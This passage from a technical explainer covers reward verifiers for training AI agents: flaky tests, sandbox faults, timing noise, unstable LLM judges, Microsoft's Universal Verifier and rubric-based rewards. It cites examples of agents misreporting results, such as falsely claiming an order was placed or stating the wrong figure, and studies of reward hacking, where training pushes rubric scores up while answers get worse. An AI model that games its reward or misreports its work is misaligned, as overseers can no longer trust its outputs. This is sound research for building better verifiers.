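### Tests that fail by chance

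Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Suppose a test suite fails a correct patch in 2% of runs. If the policy has mastered a task and all eight attempts in a group are correct, the suite rejects at least one of them in $1 - 0.98^8$, or 15%, of such groups. When it rejects exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35, although all eight should get zero.

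Individual tests must be very stable to keep a suite's failure rate at 2%. In a suite of 52 tests, about the number in a typical SWE-bench task, each test could fail only once in about 2,600 runs. If each test failed independently 2% of the time, the suite would reject 65% of correct patches.

Running the suite again helps, but the rule for combining the results matters. Suppose that a wrong patch also has a 2% chance of passing on any run, and that the runs are independent:

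| Rule | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Average runs, correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 2% | 1 / 1 |
| Retry once after a failure | 0.04% | 4% | 1.02 / 1.98 |
| Majority of three, stopping when two agree | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.04 / 2.04 |
| All three must pass | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 2.94 / 1.02 |

If 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, retrying after a failure accepts about 39 wrong patches, while the majority vote accepts about one. The vote doubles the testing time, but that adds only about a minute to attempts that may last more than half an hour.

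Rerunning a test corrects only the errors that change from run to run. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests behind 1,929 archived verdicts from a self-improving coding agent, three times with normal computing power and three times with very little. The normal runs disagreed in two cases. In another 23, all six reruns agreed but contradicted the archived verdict. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated reruns couldn't reach, and seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The other seven contradictions had no clear cause and disappeared on a second machine. A majority vote on the first machine would have settled the two inconsistent cases but repeated the same disputed verdict in the other 23.

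A developer can also remove flaky tasks before training, by running the tests many times on the reference solution. Teams differ in how many runs they use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use three, which removed 6.8% of the candidate tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, requires stable results over eight. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, use 50, and blame most of the flakiness on calls to external services and floating-point inaccuracies. The chance of seeing at least one failure depends strongly on this number:

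| Suite's random failure rate | 3 runs | 8 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 15% | 64% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 94% | nearly 100% |

Three or eight runs will miss most test suites that fail in 2% of runs. Catching one with 95% probability takes about 149 runs. Tests that are stable on the reference solution may still be flaky on a correct patch that works differently.

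### Failures of the training system

The machines that run the environments fail too. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) audited early attempts and found that roughly 16% of them contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated system in which the agent works. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes a sensible way to score attempts that crash. If the server flags the crash as a server fault, the training system drops the attempt before calculating advantages. If the agent caused the crash, for instance with an endless loop, the attempt scores zero like any other failure. Suppose four of eight attempts would succeed, but the server crashes during one of those four. Scoring the crash as a failure gives that attempt an advantage of −0.72. Dropping it first leaves three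 successes among seven attempts, with an advantage of +1.07 for each success and −0.80 for each failure.

The distinction is necessary because the agent's behaviour affects which attempts crash. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that incorrect zero scores from faulty environments correlate with that behaviour, so they bias training instead of only adding noise. For example, if thorough testing uses more memory and the server often runs out, the agent learns to test less. But if every crash were excused, an agent could avoid a bad score by crashing its own environment.

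Retrying an interrupted action can also do damage. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during training, points out that the system may not know whether the action had no effect, finished, or stopped partway. In the airline task, repeating an interrupted refund could pay the customer twice. Restoring the whole environment to an earlier state is safer.

### Rewards for speed

When the task is to make a program faster, the verifier has to measure time, and no two measurements are quite the same. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built a benchmark of 69 software tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps in which the agent extends its own earlier code. (This is a different Zeng from the one behind Dockerless.) In 18 of the tasks, each step asks the agent to speed up part of a library without changing its output. The reward for step $k$ is

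$$r_k = c \cdot v$$

where $c$ is 1 if the output is correct and $v$ is 1 if the speedup $s$ exceeds a threshold $s_{\text{ref}}$. Otherwise they are 0. The speedup is the geometric mean over the step's $n$ functions, with no function counted as slower than before:

$$s = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max(1, s_i)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

If three functions run at 4, 2 and 0.8 times their original speed, $s$ is $(4 \times 2 \times 1)^{1/3} = 2$. Multiplying by $c$ means that fast but wrong code scores zero. A drawback of the floor of 1 is that an agent gets the same score for slowing a function down as for leaving it unchanged.

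The threshold is the speedup measured for the reference solution, which ranges from 1.2 to 37.6 times the original speed. Most of the rewards depend on this threshold, because 94.3% of the optimization attempts across nine models gave correct output. Of the attempts that failed, 88.2% were correct but not fast enough. An attempt has to beat the threshold, so if measurement errors are symmetric, even the reference solution would fail about half the time when measured again. The paper specifies neither a number of repeated timings nor a margin for noise.

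In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), unchanged programs measured within 2% of their original speed, but one optimized program's total running time had a standard deviation of 14.5% of its mean. Timing noise measured on the slow original can therefore greatly underestimate the noise in the faster version. If an attempt is truly 10% faster than the threshold and has this much random variation, a single timing would fail it about 25% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. Averaging nine independent timings would reduce that to about 2%. Small errors in the baseline also matter, since raising every baseline time by 1% would have given a positive reward to 50 correct submissions that had received zero.

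In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change the result. The team generated larger inputs that took longer to process and separated fast programs from slow ones. They also moved the timing to dedicated machines. On the training machines, rerunning the same program changed its rank among human solutions by an average of 41.2 percentage points.

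With these changes and a reward that also protected correctness, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote correct solutions that ranked in the faster half of human submissions 50.4% of the time, compared with 30.7% after training for correctness alone. With the original tests, adding running time to the reward had improved results by at most 5%.

### Judges that change their minds

A language model acting as judge can also give different verdicts on the same comparison. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. For the main judge, the rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so close cases are the least reliable.

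Judges of whole agent attempts can also give different answers when asked the same question again, and how often they do seems to depend on the type of question. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge classified how honestly agents had reported 774 incomplete pieces of work. It gave the same answer all eight times in 91.1% of cases. The judges in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had the harder job of finding the exact step where an agent went wrong. They gave the same answer all three times on 5 to 19 of 20 attempts, depending on the judge.

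Voting makes a judge's verdict more consistent but won't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The MiMo team uses disagreement between repeated judgements, and between different judge models, to find ambiguous criteria that need rewriting. For tasks where an agent has to trigger a known security bug, *MiMo-V2.6* replaces the judge with a program that compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report.

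### Live websites and local imitations

On a live website, an item can sell out or a page can change between two identical attempts, so the reward depends partly on luck. Live services also make it hard to start every attempt from the same state, and the agent's actions have real consequences. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that agents in training may send real requests or post to the web.

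The MiMo team therefore trains office agents on local imitations. It collects real files, and a group of agents builds software that reproduces the real tools' supported operations, state changes, output formats and error messages. All data stays on the local machine, and each attempt runs in its own sandbox, which the system can restore to a fixed initial state. This removes network variation and rate limits. Rate limits would matter because each training step uses about 25,000 attempts across all types of task. WebHarbor's replica websites serve the same purpose for web agents.

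Agents trained on imitation websites may never encounter a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), a redesigned page or another customer buying the last item. They can also learn to rely on quirks that the real websites don't have.

Even a stand-in for a simple service can cause false rejections. Some coding environments replace the internet with a local store of software packages, which also stops agents from downloading the published fix. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a store containing only the packages that the reference solutions needed. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks, so checking the store against them alone would have found no problem, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed every time. On one task, three models had each chosen a version of a library that the store didn't have. All six patches passed once the packages they needed were available.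 The team had picked tasks where this problem was likely, so 40% is not a typical failure rate.

A developer can restore some realism by adding obstacles to the imitation website, such as sold-out items and expired logins. Every attempt in a group should meet the same obstacles, so that differences in reward still come from the agent. If agents have to work on live sites, the verifier needs to distinguish failures the agent caused from those outside its control.

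### The Universal Verifier

Early automatic judges of web agents did poorly. On AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 attempts labelled by experts, no language-model judge tested had a precision above 70%. Some of the labels may also be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Rosset, Sharma and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and considered 8 of them failures. They call this a false positive rate of 27%, but they divided by the number of attempts marked as successful rather than the number that actually failed.

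The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, built a system called the Universal Verifier for agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. It works in several stages:

1. **A model writes the rubric from the task alone.** If the same model call wrote and scored the rubric, it would tend to choose criteria that fit what the agent had done. The model must also not invent requirements. In a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, an early rubric asked for ticket prices and links that the user never mentioned. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With those criteria removed, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.
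2. **Some criteria are conditional.** If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none, the criterion for ordinary blueberries counts only if organic ones are unavailable.
3. **The verifier selects screenshots for each criterion.** A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the verifier examines the best few for each. Showing a model all the screenshots at once makes details easy to miss, and keeping only the last few can lose an important one.
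4. **The verifier scores the rubric twice**, first from the agent's actions and text, then with the screenshots. Differences can expose invented claims, and the screenshots override what the agent wrote. In one case, the agent reported an improvement of 6.2% when the page it had opened gave 2.8%.
5. **A separate pass looks for side effects**, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One agent had to compare shipping options for a car part, and it also put the part in the shopping cart.
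6. **The verifier gives an outcome verdict** by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A final stage then records what went wrong and where.

A verifier should deduct points for an early mistake only once. One agent had to find the band member with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick and lost points for that, but kept the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

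The rubric also leaves the process reward unchanged when the agent fails because of something it couldn't avoid, such as a CAPTCHA, a login wall without a supplied password, a closed business or a sold-out item. It reduces the reward for avoidable failures, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information, skipping a step or giving up after a single failed attempt.

Verifying a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, many of them in parallel. Repeating the last scoring stages and combining the results makes the verdict more consistent but adds calls.

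### A blocked purchase with two scores

The process reward is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{earned points}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{maximum points}_i}$$

where $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. The outcome reward $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the user's goal was reached and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user asks for a certain kettle from a certain shop, in blue, or in white if blue is sold out. The rubric gives 3 points for finding the right kettle, 2 for choosing blue, 2 for putting one in the cart and 3 for placing the order. Another 2 points for choosing white apply only if blue is sold out. Blue is available, so the maximum is 10. The shop then demands a login before anything can go in the cart, and the agent has no password. Here are five possible attempts:

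| Attempt | Points | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stops and reports the login wall | 10/10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: picks the wrong kettle, then reports the wall | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| C: reaches the wall but claims to have placed the order | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D: finds the kettle at another shop, buys it and says so | 10/10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| E: does the same as D but adds an unwanted warranty | 10/12 | 0.83 | 0 |

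Attempt A gets points for the cart and the order because the wall made both impossible. Attempt B loses points only for the wrong kettle. Attempt D succeeds because the verifier assumes that most users care more about getting the kettle than about which shop sells it, unless they say otherwise. For Attempt E, the step that checks for side effects adds a criterion worth 2 points, and the agent fails it.

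### How often it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 attempts by Microsoft's small web agent Fara-7B, with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 of them. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other 106, with two people for each attempt. The comparison includes two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, each with its original model and with the newer GPT-5.2. These are the results for the outcome labels, with false acceptance and false rejection rates in per cent:

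| Verifier | In-house: accept / reject / kappa | Browserbase: accept / reject / kappa |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 / 24 / 0.31 | 60 / 12 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 / 44 / 0.43 | 28 / 18 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 / 33 / 0.44 | 40 / 12 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 / 57 / 0.33 | 26 / 29 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 / 32 / 0.64 | 8 / 31 / 0.58 |

The paper's abstract reports a false acceptance rate "near zero" for its verifier, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge. Those two higher figures are in-house results with the judges' original models. The introduction instead reports a drop from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. The 1% to 8% range covers both data sets, but "over 30%" doesn't fit WebJudge's 22%. The in-house comparison is fairer when every system uses GPT-5.2, which gives rates of 10% for WebVoyager, 7% for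 WebJudge and 1% for the paper's verifier.

The Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from its design and partly from the model it uses, although the paper attributes it to the design alone. With GPT-4o, the verifier's false acceptance rate on the in-house set was 36%, not much better than WebVoyager's 45%. Kappa improved more, from 0.31 to 0.53. The design clearly improves overall agreement, but the very low false acceptance rate also depends on a strict model. Because of that strictness, the verifier also rejects almost a third of the correct attempts.

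The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other also needs qualifying, because the table uses labels that the Browserbase annotators could revise after seeing the verifier's reasoning. Against the labels they gave before seeing it, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. The verifier also rejected 62% of the attempts those initial labels marked correct.

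Some of the changed labels were real corrections. One annotator had passed an agent that applied all the right filters to find the cheapest used Porsche, without noticing a cheaper one in the results. But a detailed argument can persuade people even when it is wrong, so the verifier's true agreement with careful reviewers is probably somewhere between the two figures. The in-house labels can't narrow that range reliably, because the team used them while developing the verifier. Judging by the reported fractions, they also include only about 59 failed attempts, so the true false acceptance rate could be 5% even if the verifier accepted none of them.

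### A human designer and an automated one

The first author developed the verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments, and it reached a kappa of about 0.7 with the in-house labels. To test whether an AI agent could do the same, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the program code and general design principles but deleted all 2,000 lines of prompts. Claude had to raise kappa without raising the false acceptance rate, and the system undid any change that broke this rule.

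The agent levelled off at a kappa of about 0.55 after roughly a day. The paper describes this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of the expert's 0.7. The expert read failures and drew general lessons from them, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones, while the agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases.

It did better when it started from the expert's finished version, and it exceeded the expert's best score. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the outcome stage. If the score was at least 95%, the verifier had to identify a specific critical problem before it could fail the attempt. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when the team repeated runs with identical prompts.

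### Credit for effort without results

Rosset and colleagues propose both scores as training signals but don't train an agent with either. The five kettle attempts suggest what would happen. These are their advantages under three possible rewards:

| Attempt | Process only | Outcome only | Outcome plus half of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reports the wall | +1.02 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| B: wrong kettle | −0.98 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
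| C: false claim | −0.98 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| D: delivers the kettle | +1.02 | +1.79 | +1.77 |
| E: unwanted warranty | −0.09 | −0.45 | −0.42 |

The process reward alone gives the agent no reason to look for another shop, because stopping politely scores as high as delivering the kettle. The outcome reward alone gives an honest report and a false claim the same low score. Adding half of the process reward to the outcome reward keeps D well ahead and ranks the honest failure above the dishonest one.

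Agents often get credit for process without achieving the result. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the verifier gave GPT-5 a process success (a score of at least 0.8) on 63.5% of tasks but an outcome success on only 39.9%. In more than a third of the process successes, therefore, the user did not get what they had asked for. The Browserbase annotators also agreed less about process than about outcome (their independent labels had a kappa of 0.45 and 0.57 respectively), so a process reward is likely to contain more error.

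The rules for blocked attempts are hard to apply. An agent gets full process credit if it reports an obstacle clearly and doesn't try an alternative, but it loses points if it gives up after one failed attempt. An agent in training could learn to stop at the first obstacle that the verifier is likely to accept as a reason for stopping.

Giving process a small weight doesn't remove this risk. As with SWE-RM's scores, a small difference becomes a large advantage when every attempt fails, so in a group of only A, B and C, A gets +1.15 no matter how small the weight is. This is useful when no alternative exists, because it teaches honest reporting where the outcome reward teaches nothing. But if another shop had the kettle and no attempt looked for it, the same update teaches the policy to stop too early. It would be safer to give process credit for stopping only when the screenshots confirm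 the obstacle and the task's author, or another attempt, has shown that there was no acceptable way around it.

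## Writing rubrics for professional work with no single right answer

Suppose a finance director gives an agent two years of accounts and asks for a spreadsheet of the firm's operating margin and a short memo explaining how it changed. The operating margin is operating income (revenue minus the costs of running the business) divided by revenue. Operating income was $6 million on revenue of $50 million in 2024, a margin of 12.0%, and $5.4 million on revenue of $60 million in 2025, a margin of 9.0%. A one-off restructuring cost of $1.2 million accounted for two percentage points of the fall. Freight accounted for the other point, rising from 4% of revenue to 5%.

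Each margin has one correct value, but many memos would serve the director well, so a single reference solution isn't enough. The usual alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that a script or a judge can check one at a time.

### Three memos and one rubric

The agent makes three attempts:

- A reports the fall to 9.0%, explains it and recommends renegotiating the freight contracts. It includes a summary, a chart and a list of next steps.
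- B is half a page of plain text. It leads with a margin of 11.0% that leaves out the restructuring cost, then gives the reported 9.0%, and recommends raising prices to cover freight.
- C looks the most professional. But its spreadsheet omits the $3 million spent on freight in 2025, so the margin comes out at 14.0%, and the memo recommends expanding because the margin has risen.

A and B are both acceptable, while C could lead the director into a bad decision. Here is a possible rubric, with the points each attempt earns:

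| Criterion | Checked by | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spreadsheet gives a 2025 margin of 9.0% | Script | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Spreadsheet gives a 2024 margin of 12.0% | Script | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Both margins are formulas, not typed numbers | Script | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Figures in the memo match the spreadsheet | Comparing the files | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Memo traces the fall to restructuring and freight | Judgment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
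| 6. Recommendation follows from the memo's analysis | Judgment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Memo opens with a summary | Judgment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8. Memo has a labelled chart | Judgment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9. Memo discusses risks | Judgment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10. Memo lists next steps | Judgment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11. Fonts and number formats are consistent | Judgment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 25 | 23 | 16 | 17 |

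C passes the consistency check because its memo repeats the spreadsheet's wrong number. The script for criterion 1 has to find the margin wherever the agent put it and accept both 9% and 0.09. Criterion 5 names the two causes, so a judge can look for them without having to work them out.

Rubrics for real professional work can be long. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 investment-banking tasks whose deliverables include spreadsheets and slides. Each rubric has 67 to 128 criteria. About 65% of all criteria have a fairly definite answer, such as those for recomputed figures (21.2% of all criteria), figures copied from a source (16.2%), required sections, labels and dates. Another 9.2% require tracing a value from one part of the deliverable to another. The remaining 26% cover visual presentation, the written argument and accounting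 conventions.

A rubric's author can often make a judgment criterion more exact. One task in *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, is to turn a video into a floor plan. Its rubric lists nine objects with their expected counts and ten pairs of objects with their relative directions, so the judge doesn't have to decide whether the plan is "accurate". *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, grades documents and spreadsheets with scripts alone and uses a model only to judge how slides and PDFs look. *Reward Engine* (2026) has a model write the checks and tells it to use a parser, a calculation or a source look-up where possible. If the model cannot measure a requirement, it must keep the requirement visible instead of dropping it.

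### A weighted sum and four alternatives

Most training systems combine the criteria with a weighted sum. The reward is the share of available points the attempt earns, as in the Universal Verifier's process reward. This gives A 0.92, B 0.64 and C 0.68, so C, the wrong memo, beats B, a correct one. The five presentation criteria are worth at most 2 points each but 9 together, and C loses only 8 points for its error. The task also didn't ask for a chart or a list of risks.

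There are several other ways to combine the same criteria:

- **A must-pass criterion.** The reward is zero if the 2025 margin is wrong.
- **A penalty.** An attempt loses 10 points if its memo reports a rise in the margin.
- **Groups.** Criteria 1–3, 4–6 and 7–11 form three groups, and a group earns its points only if every criterion in it holds.
- **One overall score.** A judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten. The marks below are what a careful judge might give.

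| Reward | A | B | C | Advantages of A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.68 | +1.14 / −0.70 / −0.44 |
| Must-pass margin | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0 | +0.85 / +0.25 / −1.10 |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.28 | +0.96 / +0.08 / −1.04 |
| Groups | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.58 / +0.58 / −1.15 |
| Overall score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.70 / +0.44 / −1.14 |

With the weighted sum, training discourages the plain correct memo more than the polished wrong one. All four alternatives fix this, but each has a drawback. A penalty works only if it is large enough, and here a 1-point penalty would only tie C with B. With the groups, A loses all 9 presentation points because it left out the risks. An overall score is hard to audit because it doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

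A rubric should have few must-pass criteria. If an agent meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time, so most attempts would earn no reward if every criterion were must-pass. For work like this memo, it seems best to require only the facts the reader will act on and to score the rest with a weighted sum.

### How rubrics became rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions:

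1. A stronger model reads the question and a reference answer. It writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the question.
3. GPT-4o-mini grades every answer. In one version it checks each criterion, and the reward is a sum with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In the other version it reads the rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10.
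4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. An answer that recommended all 780 could earn over a third of the weighted sum by applying the formula, using the patient's data and describing the acidosis as severe.

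The overall score worked better than the weighted sum. In the main comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat a judge that had neither rubric nor reference answer by up to 31% in relative terms. The advantage over a judge that had the reference answer was smaller. In a follow-up that trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, these were the scores:

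| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer helped no more than the reference answer itself. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Weighting criteria by importance may still matter, because HealthBench also adds up points and so may miss fatal errors. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the final evaluation, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model tends to accept.

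### Expert criteria and what they cost

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions in finance and law, with 19,356 criteria for grading the answers. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria. A criterion should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information needed to apply it. The expert first picks one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a weight between −10 and +10. Negative criteria describe faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that has nothing to do with the question. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the score is

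$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

so a fault subtracts points, and an answer without faults can reach 1.

One finance question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock. Its rubric gives 10 points for the correct liquidity ratio formula and another 10 for naming at least three numerical warning signs. On these two criteria, an answer with the wrong formula and three warning signs therefore scores the same as one with the right formula and no warning signs. Another criterion gives 10 points for stating all four steps of a response plan, which fits poorly with the rule that each criterion should test one thing.

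Other experts reviewed the finished criteria and accepted 93.9% of them. They agreed less on whether particular answers met the criteria, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. The two bankers who judged each criterion for Dücker and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.82, perhaps because the contents of a spreadsheet are easier to agree on than the quality of advice.

Writing criteria takes a lot of expert time, though few teams publish how much. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, needed about 150 hours of work from six people, even though language models wrote the first drafts. The reviewers also made presentations of varying completeness to test whether the rubrics scored them correctly. The banking rubrics have a median of 104 criteria. If writing and checking each criterion took five minutes, a single rubric would take almost nine hours, while the task itself takes a banker about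 five hours. That time may be justified for a rubric that will grade thousands of attempts, but it limits how many different tasks a developer can write rubrics for.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that expert criteria are worth the expense. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data. Their rubric writers read several models' answers and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. They then test each criterion on the judge, the model that will apply it. A writer grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer to reverse the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion prohibited alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. The writer fixed this by defining poetic alliteration in the criterion.

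Their reward has three parts:

$$R = \text{required} + \alpha \cdot \text{bonus} - \beta \cdot \text{penalty}$$

The required and bonus parts of the reward are the shares of required and bonus criteria that the answer meets, and the penalty is the share of penalty criteria that it violates. Meeting a bonus criterion can raise the reward, but missing one doesn't lower it, and the answer gets no credit for avoiding faults.

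The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and about 900 training prompts, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to zero, so it didn't test the bonus or the penalty. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and its success rates on two outside benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These results come from a single training run. In a simulated company, rubric rewards also raised a much larger model's success rate on held-out agent tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%. The larger model also improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on the shop tasks in τ²-Bench, which is better evidence because that benchmark mainly compares databases and doesn't use the rubrics.

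Models can write the criteria far more cheaply than experts, but they leave out much of what experts include. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the best rubric-writing model recovered about 31% of the experts' criteria for chat prompts and 47% for prompts with detailed instructions. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the physicians' rubrics did no better than a model's, but that model had a reference answer to work from. A sensible compromise is to have an expert write or check a reference answer and have a model draft the rubric from it.

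### Compiling a rubric into code

Once the criteria are written, a developer can try to turn all of them into a program. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a model drafts each rubric, experts revise it, and a coding agent writes the checks. When the program's scores differ from the experts', the team revises the rubric or the code and tries again. The rubrics also penalize unrequested changes that the user would have to repair.

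Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, tested how far code can go on written answers. Models translated general criteria such as coherence into Python functions, which then had to pick the better of two responses. The table gives the share of correct choices, in per cent. The range covers nine versions of the code, from three models with three sets of tools:

| Evaluator | HealthBench | Arguments | Helpfulness |
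|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge with the rubric | 52 | 76 | 62 |
| Rubric as code | 40–53 | 67–91 | 58–75 |

The best programs did well on two of the three sets, but a developer would need labelled examples to find out which program is best. None of them did much better than guessing on the medical questions. Some of the code was also faulty. For example, one function declared a maximum of 20 points when its parts added up to 19.

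The fastest programs took 0.009 seconds per evaluation, compared with 1.7 seconds for the judge, though speed matters little for long agent tasks. The greater benefit is that anyone can read the code and see how it reaches a score. Dhole and colleagues did not use the programs as training rewards, and they warn that a policy could learn to trigger the checks without doing what the criteria intend. In the margin example, code suits the first three criteria because it can recompute the numbers, but a program that looked for the words "restructuring" and "freight" would be a poor check of criterion 5.

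### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Several experiments in 2026 showed that training on rubrics can raise the rubric score while making the answers worse. The experiments used medical and science questions, writing and chat, so their numbers may not carry over to spreadsheets and memos.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. A constant difference in leniency would not explain this divergence. On science questions, the stronger judge's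 score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Such a gap can come from a judge that applies the criteria wrongly or from criteria that leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure judging errors, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

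Of the judge's errors, 36% came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, 35% from giving credit for something the answer had only implied, and 29% from accepting a related point in place of the required one. In the margin example, this would be like passing criterion 5 when the memo mentions freight but not restructuring.

A better judge did not solve the problem. The three panel models preferred answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended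 on whether statements were true or on what the answer left out. This probably explains the longer answers, but the researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric to confirm it.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the damage comes from the weighted sum. The experiments compare two scores for answers to medical questions. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, written by physicians, on whether the answer gets the important decision right for this user. A language model graded both. These are the averages for a 4-billion-parameter model:

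| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
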